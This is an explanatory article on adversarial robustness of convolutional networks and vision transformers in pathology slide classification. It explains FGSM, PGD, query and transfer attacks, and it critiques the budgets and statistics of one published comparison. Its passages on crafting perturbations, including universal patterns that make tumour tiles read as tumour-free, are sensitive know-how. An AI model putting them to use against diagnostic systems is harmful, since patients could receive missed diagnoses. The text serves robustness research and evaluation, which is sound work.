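# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers and convolutional networks in computational pathology

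## Slides, tiles, two kinds of network and adversarial perturbations

Computational pathology is the analysis of digitised tissue slides by computer, now mostly with neural networks. These networks sort tumours into subtypes, and some predict from the appearance of the tissue whether a virus or a mutation is present. As with other image networks, someone who knows how the network computes its answer can change that answer by altering the pixels by amounts too small to see. Adversarial robustness is resistance to such changes. Most of the networks used in the field are convolutional networks (CNNs) or vision transformers (ViTs). Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) reported in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* that transformers resist attack far better than CNNs, and recommended them for clinical products.

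### From a glass slide to a prediction

A slide holds a slice of tissue a few micrometres thick. The laboratory stains the tissue with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide through a microscope lens, commonly at 20× magnification, where one pixel covers about half a micrometre. *Development and Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Ovarian Cancer* gives 60,000 by 40,000 pixels as an example size for the resulting whole-slide image. That is 2.4 billion pixels, more than a standard network can process at once in a graphics card's memory.

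Software therefore cuts the slide into small square tiles. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used tiles of 512 by 512 pixels at 0.5 µm per pixel, so each tile covers a square of tissue about a quarter of a millimetre wide. A slide of 2.4 billion pixels would yield about 9,000 tiles if tissue filled it. The researchers discarded blank and blurred tiles, which an edge detector can find easily because they contain few edges, and drew 100 of the rest at random from each slide. Because dyes and scanners differ between laboratories, they also matched the tiles to a common colour reference using the Macenko method, a form of stain normalisation.

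Current work mostly uses smaller network inputs at the same scale. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026), for example, takes 448-pixel tiles at 40× and shrinks them to 224 pixels, which gives about half a micrometre per pixel.

Each tile then passes through the encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called a feature vector. In *A Weakly Supervised Approach for HPV Status Prediction in Oropharyngeal Carcinoma*, a CNN reduces each 256-pixel tile, which holds 196,608 colour values, to 1,024 features. An aggregator then combines the tiles into one prediction for the slide. It may average the tile scores, as Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues did, or learn which tiles to weight more heavily.

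Training labels come from the pathology report, which gives a diagnosis for the whole slide but not for individual tiles. Outlining every lesion by hand would take experts far too long. One common alternative is to give every tile its slide's label, as Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues did. This mislabels some tiles, such as healthy kidney on a slide of clear cell carcinoma, but with enough tiles the errors tend to have little effect. The other common method is multiple instance learning, which treats the slide as a bag of tiles with one label. In the simplest version, as *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* explains, a bag is positive if at least one of its tiles is positive, and the network must learn to identify which. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) introduced the usual neural form, in which a network encodes each tile, combines the codes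 with a learned weighting that ignores their order, and turns the result into a probability.

### How a ResNet reads a tile

The CNN in most of these comparisons is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network designed for photographs and introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its basic operation is the convolution. The network lays a filter, which is a small grid of weights, over one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products. It then repeats this at the next spot with the same weights, so a filter might respond to a dark-to-light edge wherever one occurs.

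The first layer applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to an input of 224 by 224 pixels, moving them two pixels at a time, and produces 64 maps of 112 by 112 values. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, also moving two positions at a time, which reduces the maps to 56 by 56. Four stages follow, with three, four, six and three blocks. Each block has three convolutions, and only the middle one, which uses 3-by-3 filters, combines values from neighbouring positions. Over the four stages, the maps shrink from 56 to 28, 14 and 7 positions on a side, while their number grows to 2,048. Later filters therefore work on values that summarise larger regions of the input.

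Each block computes

$$y = F(x) + x,$$

where x is the block's input and F its three convolutions. The added x is a shortcut that lets the block learn a correction to its input instead of a whole new representation, and it made very deep networks trainable. After the last stage the network averages each of the 2,048 maps over its 49 positions. One final layer turns the 2,048 averages into class scores, and the softmax function turns those into probabilities that sum to one.

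### How a vision transformer reads a tile

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Its model ViT-B/16 ("B" for the base size, 16 for the patch width) divides each tile into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-pixel tile gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and the network multiplies them by a learned matrix to get the patch embedding, a vector that in this model also has 768 entries.

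The network then puts a learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence to collect information about the whole image. It also adds a learned position code to every vector, because later operations would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left out the position codes, accuracy in a test with five labelled photographs per class fell from 64.2% to 61.4%.

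The 197 vectors then pass through 12 layers, each of which begins with self-attention. From every vector the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares each query with all the keys, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and replaces each vector by the weighted sum of the values:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = Av.$$

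Here z is the whole sequence of vectors and D_h is the length of a query, 64 in this model. Twelve such "heads" run in parallel, and the layer merges their outputs. A small two-layer network then processes each vector separately. Both steps have shortcuts like those of the ResNet. At the end, a linear layer computes the class scores from the class token.

In the ResNet, a single altered pixel affects at most 16 of the 12,544 positions in each first-layer map, and its influence widens gradually from layer to layer. In the ViT, it changes one patch embedding, and after one round of self-attention it can affect every vector in the sequence. Each layer of a CNN is designed to combine neighbouring positions, whereas a transformer must learn most spatial relations from data and therefore needs more of it. When pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs without strong regularisation, the transformers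 scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. They matched or outperformed the ResNets only when pretrained on 14 million to 300 million images.

Pathology has since supplied data on that scale. In 2022 Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues described CNNs as by far the most used networks in the field, but the leading encoders are now mostly transformers. *DistillPath* (2026) lists UNI, Virchow2, H-optimus-1 and Prov-GigaPath among the recent foundation models (large encoders pretrained on many slides without labels) that use ViT designs, with 22 million to more than a billion parameters. All eight encoders in the benchmark *PRISM* (2026) are ViTs. *MOSAIC* (2026), which compares twelve tile encoders, includes a ResNet-50 trained on photographs as its convolutional reference. Someone building a pathology system in 2026 has therefore probably already chosen a transformer for its accuracy,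 and needs to know how well that particular model withstands attacks.

### Why tiny changes add up

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model err. "Small" usually means that no single pixel value changes by more than a set limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε. Pixel values in an ordinary 8-bit image run from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is a grey level. If the values run from 0 to 1 instead, a budget of one grey level is ε = 1/255, or about 0.004.

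Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with a linear model why so little can be enough. Suppose a model scores a tile by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the products, with a positive total meaning "tumour". The attacker raises every pixel value whose weight is negative by ε and lowers every one whose weight is positive by ε. Every change now pushes the score down. With n pixel values and an average weight of size m, the score falls by

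$$\varepsilon \, m \, n.$$

A 224-pixel tile has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and the budget is one grey level. Changing one value then moves the score by 0.00004, but changing all of them together moves it by 5.9. A score of 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of tumour in a logistic model, would fall to −2.9, a probability of 5%.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel value moves up or down by one grey level at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift in the score is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from an adversarial perturbation. A network can therefore tolerate scanner noise and still fail under attack, so testing with random noise cannot replace adversarial testing.

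Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, although nonlinear, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same method to work. Their best-known example is a photograph that GoogLeNet, a CNN, classifies differently after each pixel value changes by about one grey level.

### Computing the perturbation

For a real network the attacker needs to know which way to move each pixel value. The gradient supplies this. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, the number that training tries to make small: it is low when the network with parameters θ gives image x its correct label y. The gradient of L with respect to x tells, for each pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one full-sized step in the direction that raises it:

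$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For logistic regression, FGSM gives exactly the worst perturbation within the budget. A logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate after FGSM with ε = 0.25 (64 grey levels), although people could still read the digits easily.

In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

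$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. For example, if a pixel starts at 120 and the budget is four grey levels, five upward steps of one level would bring it to 125, but the projection holds it at 124. Attackers usually also clip to the valid range from 0 to 255 and start from a random point within the budget.

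PGD may not find the worst perturbation in the budget, because the loss has many peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several small test images and found peaks of nearly equal height, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence for the handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs they used, but weaker evidence for a large transformer classifying tissue images. A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable at that budget, but an attack may fail only because it was poor.

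### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which means the attacker needs the target model's parameters to compute gradients. In pathology, attackers can often get these parameters because many encoders are public. *PRISM* loads all of its models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and an attacker could do the same. A hospital might keep the classifier on top of the encoder private, but the attacker doesn't need it. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a form of PGD to make an encoder's features for the altered tile as different as possible from those for the original, and the downstream classifiers failed as a result.

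A query attack needs only the target model's outputs. The attacker submits an altered tile, checks the score, keeps the change if it helped, and repeats. The Square attack, one of the six that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran, does this with square blocks of colour at random positions. Its strength depends on how many queries the attacker can make, so a result is hard to interpret without that number.

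In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model of their own, without using the target. They then apply it unchanged to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes.

Papers often call both query and transfer attacks "black-box", even though they differ greatly in what the attacker can do. AutoAttack, another of the six, combines two gradient attacks, PGD and FAB, with Square, a query attack, so its success rate mixes white-box and query access.

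### Counting the damage

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images whose prediction the attack changes, and it depends on which images are included. Suppose a network classifies 180 of 200 tiles correctly, and an attack changes its prediction for 90 of those 180 and 5 of the other 20. The ASR is 47.5% (95 of 200) over all tiles and 50% (90 of 180) over the correctly classified ones. The gap widens when the network misclassifies more tiles before the attack.

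Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give the denominator of their percentages as 450 tiles in their results, but as 450 tiles per class, or 1,350 in total, in their methods. The total was probably 450, because nearly every percentage corresponds to a whole number of tiles out of 450. For example, the 50.22% for PGD against the ResNet at the highest of their three main strengths is 226 tiles.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead. It is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Consider five slides, three with the disease and two without:

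| Slide | Disease | Score before attack | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B | yes | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | yes | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| D | no | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| E | no | 0.20 | 0.40 |

There are six pairs of a diseased and a healthy slide. Before the attack, the diseased slide scores higher in all but the pair of C and D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. After the attack, it scores higher only in the pair of A and E, so the AUROC is 1/6, or 0.17.

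An attack can push AUROC below 0.5, the score of a model with no information, because the attacker uses the correct labels to lower the scores of diseased slides and raise those of healthy ones. A strong enough attack reverses the ranking. In the gastric cancer task of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, PGD reduced the ResNet's AUROC from 0.782 to 0.029 at ε = 0.00075 (0.19 of a grey level, if pixel values run from 0 to 1) and to 0.000 at twice that ε. Reversing the ranking at 0.029 would give 0.971, but only someone who knew that an attacker had altered every image would think of doing so.

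The two measures can also disagree. If an attack halves all five original scores, their order does not change, so the AUROC stays at 0.83. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the model no longer classifies any slide as diseased. Three of the five predictions (A, B and D) have changed, so the ASR is 60%. The attack in the table severely disrupted the ranking but changed only two predictions.

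## Matching the models and setting the size of the perturbation

If an attack changes half of a CNN's predictions and a tenth of a ViT's, the gap may come from the architecture or from any of several other differences between two off-the-shelf networks. The gap also depends on the perturbation budget, ε. No attack succeeds when ε is zero, and every undefended network fails when ε is large enough, so a gap can appear only at intermediate values.

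### What differs besides the architecture

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues matched the training they did themselves. They trained both networks on the same slides, and the two performed about equally well before any attack, with AUROCs of 0.960 for the ResNet and 0.958 for the ViT in sorting kidney cancers into three subtypes. But the networks started from models that had been pretrained differently. Their transformer has 768 features, so it is probably a base-size ViT, which has about 86 million parameters, compared with about 25 million for a ResNet-50.

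Pretraining data may matter more than model size. A network pretrained on 14 million photographs may separate the classes more widely than one pretrained on 1.3 million, so that an attacker has to change an image more to alter the prediction, whatever the architecture. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) reports a related test on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ResNets misclassify them. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k collection raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN, from 35.8% to 52.6%, and that of Swin-B, a transformer, from 34.4% to 49.9%. Each network gained about 16 points from the extra data, while the gap between the two architectures stayed under 3 points.

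Parameter count is a poor measure of what a network can do. The largest CNN tested by Pinto and colleagues was a 936-million-parameter model from BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets, yet it was slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs than ConvNeXt-B, which has 88 million parameters. ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 have almost the same number of parameters, but ViT-L/16 needs four times the computation because it cuts the image into four times as many patches. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues added a BiT model to their comparison to control for both size and pretraining, and found it about as vulnerable as the ResNet. How well this controls for size depends on which BiT they used, since the smallest has 25 million parameters, the same as a ResNet-50.

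Training recipes also differ. Transformers overfit easily, so their developers usually train them with strong augmentation, or random changes to the training images. CutMix, for example, pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes their labels accordingly. Training on such unusual inputs may by itself make a network more resistant to some attacks. Developers usually train ResNets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one step size to every parameter. They mostly train transformers with AdamW, which adapts the step size to each parameter. The two optimisers can give the same network different weights, and therefore different distances between its training images and the decision boundary.

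The models also differ in their normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network in a steady range. After training, the batch normalisation in a ResNet rescales each feature map by a mean and variance saved from the training images. These may no longer fit when an attack shifts the values inside the network. The layer normalisation in a ViT computes its mean and variance from each input image, so it partly adjusts to the shift. If this makes the ViT harder to attack, a CNN with layer normalisation, such as ConvNeXt, might be just as hard to attack.

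In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, a perturbation of size ε can move the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of input values. A 512-pixel tile has 5.2 times as many values as a 224-pixel tile, so with the same m, the same ε moves the score 5.2 times as far. Resizing the tile after the attack can weaken the perturbation. If the attacker perturbs a 512-pixel tile and the software then shrinks it to 224 pixels, each new pixel averages about five old ones, and opposite changes cancel unless the attacker computes the gradient through the resizing step.

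Even without an attack, the way images are resized and cropped can change which model ranks higher. Pinto and colleagues first used the same resizing and cropping for every model, then repeated the test with the settings that a public model library recommends for each. The smallest BiT's accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.1% on ordinary photographs and from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A, where it moved from well below ViT-B/16 to slightly above it.

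The choice of attack can also make a comparison unfair. *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023), a survey, points out that most comparisons use attacks designed for CNNs. PGD needs only a gradient, so it works on either kind of network, but step sizes and iteration counts that suit a ResNet may make the attack too weak against a transformer, which would then look more robust than it is.

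### Two attempts at a fair comparison on photographs

By 2021, several studies had reported that transformers withstand attacks better than CNNs. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that two of these studies had compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT more than three times its size and had trained the two models differently. For a closer match, they paired ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small ViT that its developers had found a way to train on ImageNet alone.

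| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25 million | 22 million |
| Training | ImageNet, 100 passes | ImageNet, 100 passes |
| Accuracy without attack | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Strong augmentation | none | RandAug, MixUp, CutMix |
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU |

They attacked both networks with AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. The ResNet still classified 17.8% of the images correctly and DeiT-S 22.1%. The attack succeeded on 77% of the images that the ResNet had originally classified correctly, compared with 71% for DeiT-S. At four grey levels, a more usual budget for photographs, the accuracy of both networks fell to 0%. The transformer's small advantage at the lower budget cannot be attributed to architecture alone, because only the transformer had trained with strong augmentation. The advantage is also far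 smaller than the several-fold difference that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues reported at similar budgets in pathology.

Since neither network withstood perturbations of four grey levels, Bai and colleagues turned to adversarial training, in which the network learns from images attacked anew at each step. They tried to train both networks with the same recipe, but no single recipe worked for both. DeiT-S failed to learn with its normal augmentation, and its accuracy under a five-step PGD attack was about 4%. Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised that to 44%. With the ResNet's recipe, DeiT-S trained stably but lost 6.6 points of accuracy on unattacked images and 8.4 points under attack. The ResNet's training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation.

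Changing the activation function, the curve that a network applies to the values between its layers, closed the gap. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope jumps at zero. GELU has nearly the same shape with the corner rounded off. Earlier work had suggested that the jump weakens adversarial training, so Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in the ResNet. At a budget of four grey levels, the ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 26.4% to 35.5%, the same as that of DeiT-S. If they had used only the standard ResNet, they would have found a 9-point lead for the transformer that came from one replaceable component.

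They found a similar false difference with another attack, which covers up to a tenth of the photograph with pieces of misleading texture. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet only 19.7%, but here augmentation accounted for the whole gap. The ResNet reached 49.1% when they added CutMix to its training, and 52.4% when they also added RandAug.

The transformer still did better on photographs that are difficult without any attack. On ImageNet-A, DeiT-S scored 12.2%, while the ResNet scored 3.2% with its standard recipe and 6.3% with the best one that Bai and colleagues could find. They attributed the remaining gap to self-attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), however, reported that CNNs with a few design elements from transformers can outperform them on such distribution-shifted images.

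Pinto and colleagues questioned whether models should be trained the same way. To match the ResNet, Bai and colleagues had cut DeiT-S from its usual 300 passes to 100 and removed some of its regularisation, which made it weaker than the version people would use in practice. DeiT-S scored 76.8% after 100 passes and 79.9% in Bai and colleagues' own 300-pass run. Pinto and colleagues therefore used the best training recipe for each family, gave nearly all of their models the same ImageNet-21k pretraining, and compared six BiT models and three ConvNeXts with two ViTs and two Swin transformers. No family did best on every test. The best CNN had an AUROC of 0.900 for telling unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, and the best transformer had 0.906. Differences within a family could be larger. The transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B have 86 and 87 million parameters, but scored 24.2% and 49.7% on ImageNet-A.

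They did not test computed perturbations, so their results apply to adversarial robustness only by analogy. A model that does better on difficult photographs isn't necessarily more robust under attack, as Bai and colleagues found with DeiT-S.

The two designs suit different questions. A hospital choosing a product needs to see each model at its best, as in Pinto and colleagues' comparison. Testing whether self-attention itself protects a network requires holding everything else constant, as Bai and colleagues tried to do. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues make both kinds of claim, recommending ViTs for products and describing their robustness as "inherent". Their comparison, in which each model had its own pretraining, could support the recommendation for those particular models. It is much weaker evidence that the robustness is inherent, because the ViT also differed from the ResNet in several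 of the ways that misled the early studies on photographs.

The mismatch tends to be even larger with foundation models. For example, the photograph-trained ResNet-50 from *MOSAIC* and a large ViT pretrained on slides differ in architecture, size, training method and the subject of their training images. A cleaner test would pretrain a ConvNeXt and a ViT with similar compute requirements on the same slides by the same method, then attach the same kind of classifier to each. It would also train each network several times, since random starting weights can produce a gap of a few points.

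### From ε to grey levels

Matching the models is of little use if the perturbation budget, ε, is unrealistic. Papers in this literature report ε in several notations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, multiplying ε by 255 converts it to grey levels. The last column below gives the largest whole number of grey levels by which a pixel value in an 8-bit file could change without exceeding the budget.

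| ε | Grey levels | Whole levels within budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.00075 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 4 |
| 20/255 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 25 |

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015 as their low, medium and high strengths, and all three are smaller than half a grey level. Take a pixel value of 200. At the high strength the attacker can raise it to 200.38, but an 8-bit file holds only whole numbers, so saving the tile rounds the value back to 200. The same happens to every other value in the tile, and the saved file is identical to the original. (Some software drops the fraction instead of rounding. It would then store 199 for a value lowered to 199.62, a change of a full level and so well over the budget.)

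A perturbation this small survives only if it is added after the software has read the file and converted the pixels to fractional numbers. An attacker would need access to the running program to do this, and could then probably change the diagnosis directly. Results at these strengths are therefore best read as measurements of how sensitive a network is, not of what a person could do by tampering with an image file.

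If a network fails under a budget of 0.38 of a grey level, an attacker with a budget of one level can do at least as much harm, because the larger budget allows all the same perturbations. But a ViT that resists attacks at 0.38 of a grey level may still fail at one level or at four, just as DeiT-S retained some accuracy at a quarter of a level and none at four. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tested one larger budget, ε = 0.1 (25.5 grey levels), which severely reduced the performance of all their models. They report no results for these attacks between 0.38 and 25.5 grey levels, a range that contains nearly all the budgets small enough for the perturbation to be hard to see and large enough for it to be saved in an image file.

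The grey levels for their study also rest on an assumption about whether the attack adds its perturbation before or after the image is normalised. Software usually normalises an image before it enters a network by subtracting the average colour of the training images and dividing by their standard deviation. With the usual ImageNet values, the divisor for the red channel is 0.229. An ε of 0.0015 therefore allows a change of 0.38 of a grey level if it applies before normalisation, but only about 0.09 (0.0015 × 0.229 × 255) in the red channel if it applies afterwards.

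The article does not state which applies. The answer could affect the comparison between the networks as well as the scale of the perturbation, because many public ViTs come with a divisor of 0.5. If each network had its own divisor and the limit applied after normalisation, the same ε would allow about twice as large a change to the ViT's tiles as to the ResNet's, which would make the ViT's resistance more impressive. A study can avoid this ambiguity by stating the limit in grey levels of the original tile.

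### How small is invisible

*Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of adversarial attacks in pathology, and it used perturbations close to the smallest change that an image file can store. The team took a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it to recognise tumour in breast tissue from PanNuke, a public collection of images with individual cell nuclei marked. Tiles of 224 by 224 pixels counted as positive if they held at least five tumour cells and as negative if they held none, which gave 1,157 positive and 878 negative tiles. Over five rounds of threefold cross-validation, the network reached a mean accuracy of 89% and an AUROC of 0.96.

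Foote and colleagues then attacked single tiles with a version of PGD that follows the gradient itself instead of its sign and stops once the network predicts a different label with enough confidence. They limited the perturbation by its average size, by its largest change to any pixel, or by the share of pixels it could change. Every attack succeeded with a maximum change of only 0.5 grey levels. They call this the minimum needed to change a pixel value, although rounding may remove the change, since 200.5 can become 200 or 201 depending on the rounding rule. The network also failed consistently when the attack could change only a fifth of the pixels.

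Attacking tiles individually requires a separate calculation for each one. Foote and colleagues also computed one universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any tile. They started from an empty pattern and went through the training tiles one by one, adjusting the pattern after each to increase the network's loss. The finished pattern fooled the network on 619 of 702 training tiles (88.2%) and on 319 of 376 new tiles that the network had previously classified correctly (84.8%).

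All of these training and test tiles contained tumour, so the pattern only had to make tumour tiles be classified as tumour-free. Missing a tumour is more dangerous for a patient than the opposite error. Causing only this error is also easier than changing predictions in both directions, because a pattern that pushes every tile towards "no tumour" would leave most tumour-free tiles correctly classified. Wang and colleagues later built universal perturbations against pathology foundation models.

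To test whether the changes would mislead a person, Foote and colleagues picked 20 tumour tiles that the network had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. A pathologist who did not know the labels judged the original and perturbed versions by the same five-cell rule, in two sets to allow for inconsistency. The pathologist recognised 17 of the 20 originals as positive in one set and 18 in the other, and 18 of the 20 perturbed tiles in both. The network had classified all 20 originals and none of the perturbed tiles correctly, because the researchers chose the tiles on that basis.

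This is good evidence that the perturbation left the diagnostic content intact, at least for one pathologist and 20 tiles. It is weaker evidence that pathologists cannot perceive the change, because nobody asked the pathologist whether a tile looked altered. A pathologist might notice a faint grain and still count the tumour cells correctly.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured how strong an attack must be before its noise becomes visible. They attacked each of three kidney tiles with PGD at 50 strengths from 0 to 0.5. One doctor, who did not know the strengths, marked whether each resulting image showed noise, and the researchers fitted a curve to the answers to find the threshold. It was ε = 0.19 for noise computed on the ResNet and 0.13 for noise computed on the ViT, or about 48 and 33 grey levels if ε is on a 0 to 1 pixel scale.

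With one observer, we can't tell how much people differ, and a pathologist with a good monitor might notice much weaker noise. Three tiles are too few to cover the variety of tissue, since noise that disappears among crowded nuclei may stand out on a pale background. The difference between 0.19 and 0.13 might come from the noise pattern, because the ViT noise followed the patch edges and a regular grid could be easier to spot. It might equally come from the choice of tiles.

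Both thresholds are surprisingly high. Forty-eight grey levels are almost a fifth of the range from black to white. One possible reason is that the perturbation never reached the limit set by ε, because PGD with a fixed number of small steps can stop well short of a large limit. Input normalisation may also explain it. If ε applied after normalisation, the ResNet threshold would be about 11 grey levels. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues describe ε = 0.1, which is below both thresholds they measured, as the limit of human perception.

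Under any of these interpretations, their high strength of 0.0015 is roughly 90 to 130 times smaller than the thresholds, so they did not need to stop there to keep the perturbation invisible. A budget of one to four grey levels could be saved in an image file and would still be hard to see if the thresholds are roughly right.

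## Attacking each network directly, with and without its gradients

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues attacked their networks on two diagnostic tasks. The first task was to classify kidney cancers as clear cell, papillary or chromophobe. The team trained on slides from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and tested on slides from 249 patients from Aachen. The second task was to distinguish diffuse from intestinal stomach cancer, with only 191 training patients from the same collection and 249 test patients from Bern. Testing on another hospital's slides makes it harder for a network to score well by recognising quirks of its training slides.

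They trained each network five times with different random seeds and averaged the AUROC over the five runs. Because the kidney task has three subtypes, they used a micro-averaged AUROC, which they computed by asking one yes-or-no question per subtype for each patient and ranking all 747 scores together.

### How far PGD lowered the AUROC

The table shows what happened when the team computed PGD perturbations from each network's own gradients.

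| Network and task | No attack | ε = 0.00025 (0.06 grey levels) | ε = 0.00075 (0.19) | ε = 0.0015 (0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, kidney | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ViT, kidney | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, stomach | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |

At the highest of these budgets, the ResNet's kidney AUROC fell by 0.531 and the ViT's by 0.131. The attacked ViT still ranked patients usefully, but the ResNet did worse than chance.

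The stomach classifier was much easier to break. The ResNet fell below chance even at the lowest budget, and at the highest budget the attack completely reversed its ranking. One likely reason is that it was a weaker classifier before the attack. A network that separates two classes poorly places many tiles close to its decision boundary, where a small perturbation is enough to change the prediction. The ViT had a similar AUROC of 0.768 before the attack. Its AUROCs under attack are only in the supplement, but the article reports that it outperformed the ResNet at all three budgets (p ≤ 0.01).

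For the kidney task, the p-values were 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01, from the lowest budget to the highest. The article describes the ViT as significantly more robust at all three, although 0.06 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. It also does not correct for multiple tests. A Bonferroni correction for three tests would lower the threshold to 0.017, and only the difference at the highest budget would remain significant.

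A p-value of 0.01 is surprisingly large for two averages 0.40 apart. With five runs per network, a t-test gives that value only if the ResNet's AUROC had a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 across runs, compared with 0.032 for the ViT. The ResNet's average of 0.429 therefore probably combines some networks that still ranked patients fairly well with others whose ranking the attack reversed. Anyone who trained a single ResNet and a single ViT could have found a much larger or much smaller gap. All the runs also used the same 249 patients, so the p-values reflect only the variation between training runs, not how much the gap would change with other patients.

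### The six attacks

PGD and FGSM perturb an image to raise the network's loss within a fixed perturbation budget. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) also follows gradients, but it searches for the nearest image that the network classifies differently, and it succeeds if that image lies within the budget.

Square, the query attack, shifts each colour channel inside a randomly placed square up or down by the full budget. With a budget of one grey level, a pink pixel with the values 230, 170 and 200 might become 231, 169 and 201. The attacker keeps a square only if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the other classes. The squares start large and shrink as the search continues.

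This trial and error is slow. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues report that Square took about 30 seconds per tile on the ViT, compared with 4.4 seconds for PGD and 0.19 seconds for FGSM.

AutoAttack combines PGD, FAB and Square, and counts a tile as broken if any of the three succeeds. Its version of PGD adjusts the step size during the attack, which removes a common source of error.

AdvDrop removes fine detail from the tile, whereas the other five attacks add a pattern to it. Its strength therefore has its own scale (20, 40 and 60 in this study), which cannot be compared with ε.

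### Success rates on 450 kidney tiles

The team ran all six attacks on the same 450 random tiles from the Aachen patients. They attacked the ResNet, the ViT and BiT, the CNN they had added to control for model size and pretraining. Each cell below gives the attack success rate for ResNet / BiT / ViT, as a percentage of all 450 tiles.

| Attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 | ε = 0.1 (25.5 grey levels) |
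|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.3 / 16.4 / 2.2 | 32.7 / 35.6 / 6.4 | 46.0 / 46.0 / 12.9 | 64.2 / 62.0 / 55.1 |
| PGD | 14.4 / 16.2 / 2.2 | 34.7 / 33.8 / 7.3 | 50.2 / 45.6 / 14.4 | 64.0 / 63.3 / 60.9 |
| FAB | 12.7 / 19.8 / 2.0 | 29.8 / 43.6 / 6.0 | 44.4 / 56.4 / 12.0 | 52.0 / 58.0 / 55.1 |
| Square | 5.8 / 2.2 / 0.6 | 13.6 / 7.6 / 2.0 | 24.0 / 15.8 / 3.1 | 54.9 / 58.0 / 55.8 |
| AutoAttack | 13.6 / 19.8 / 2.0 | 33.1 / 44.4 / 6.4 | 48.7 / 56.9 / 13.3 | 54.9 / 58.0 / 55.8 |

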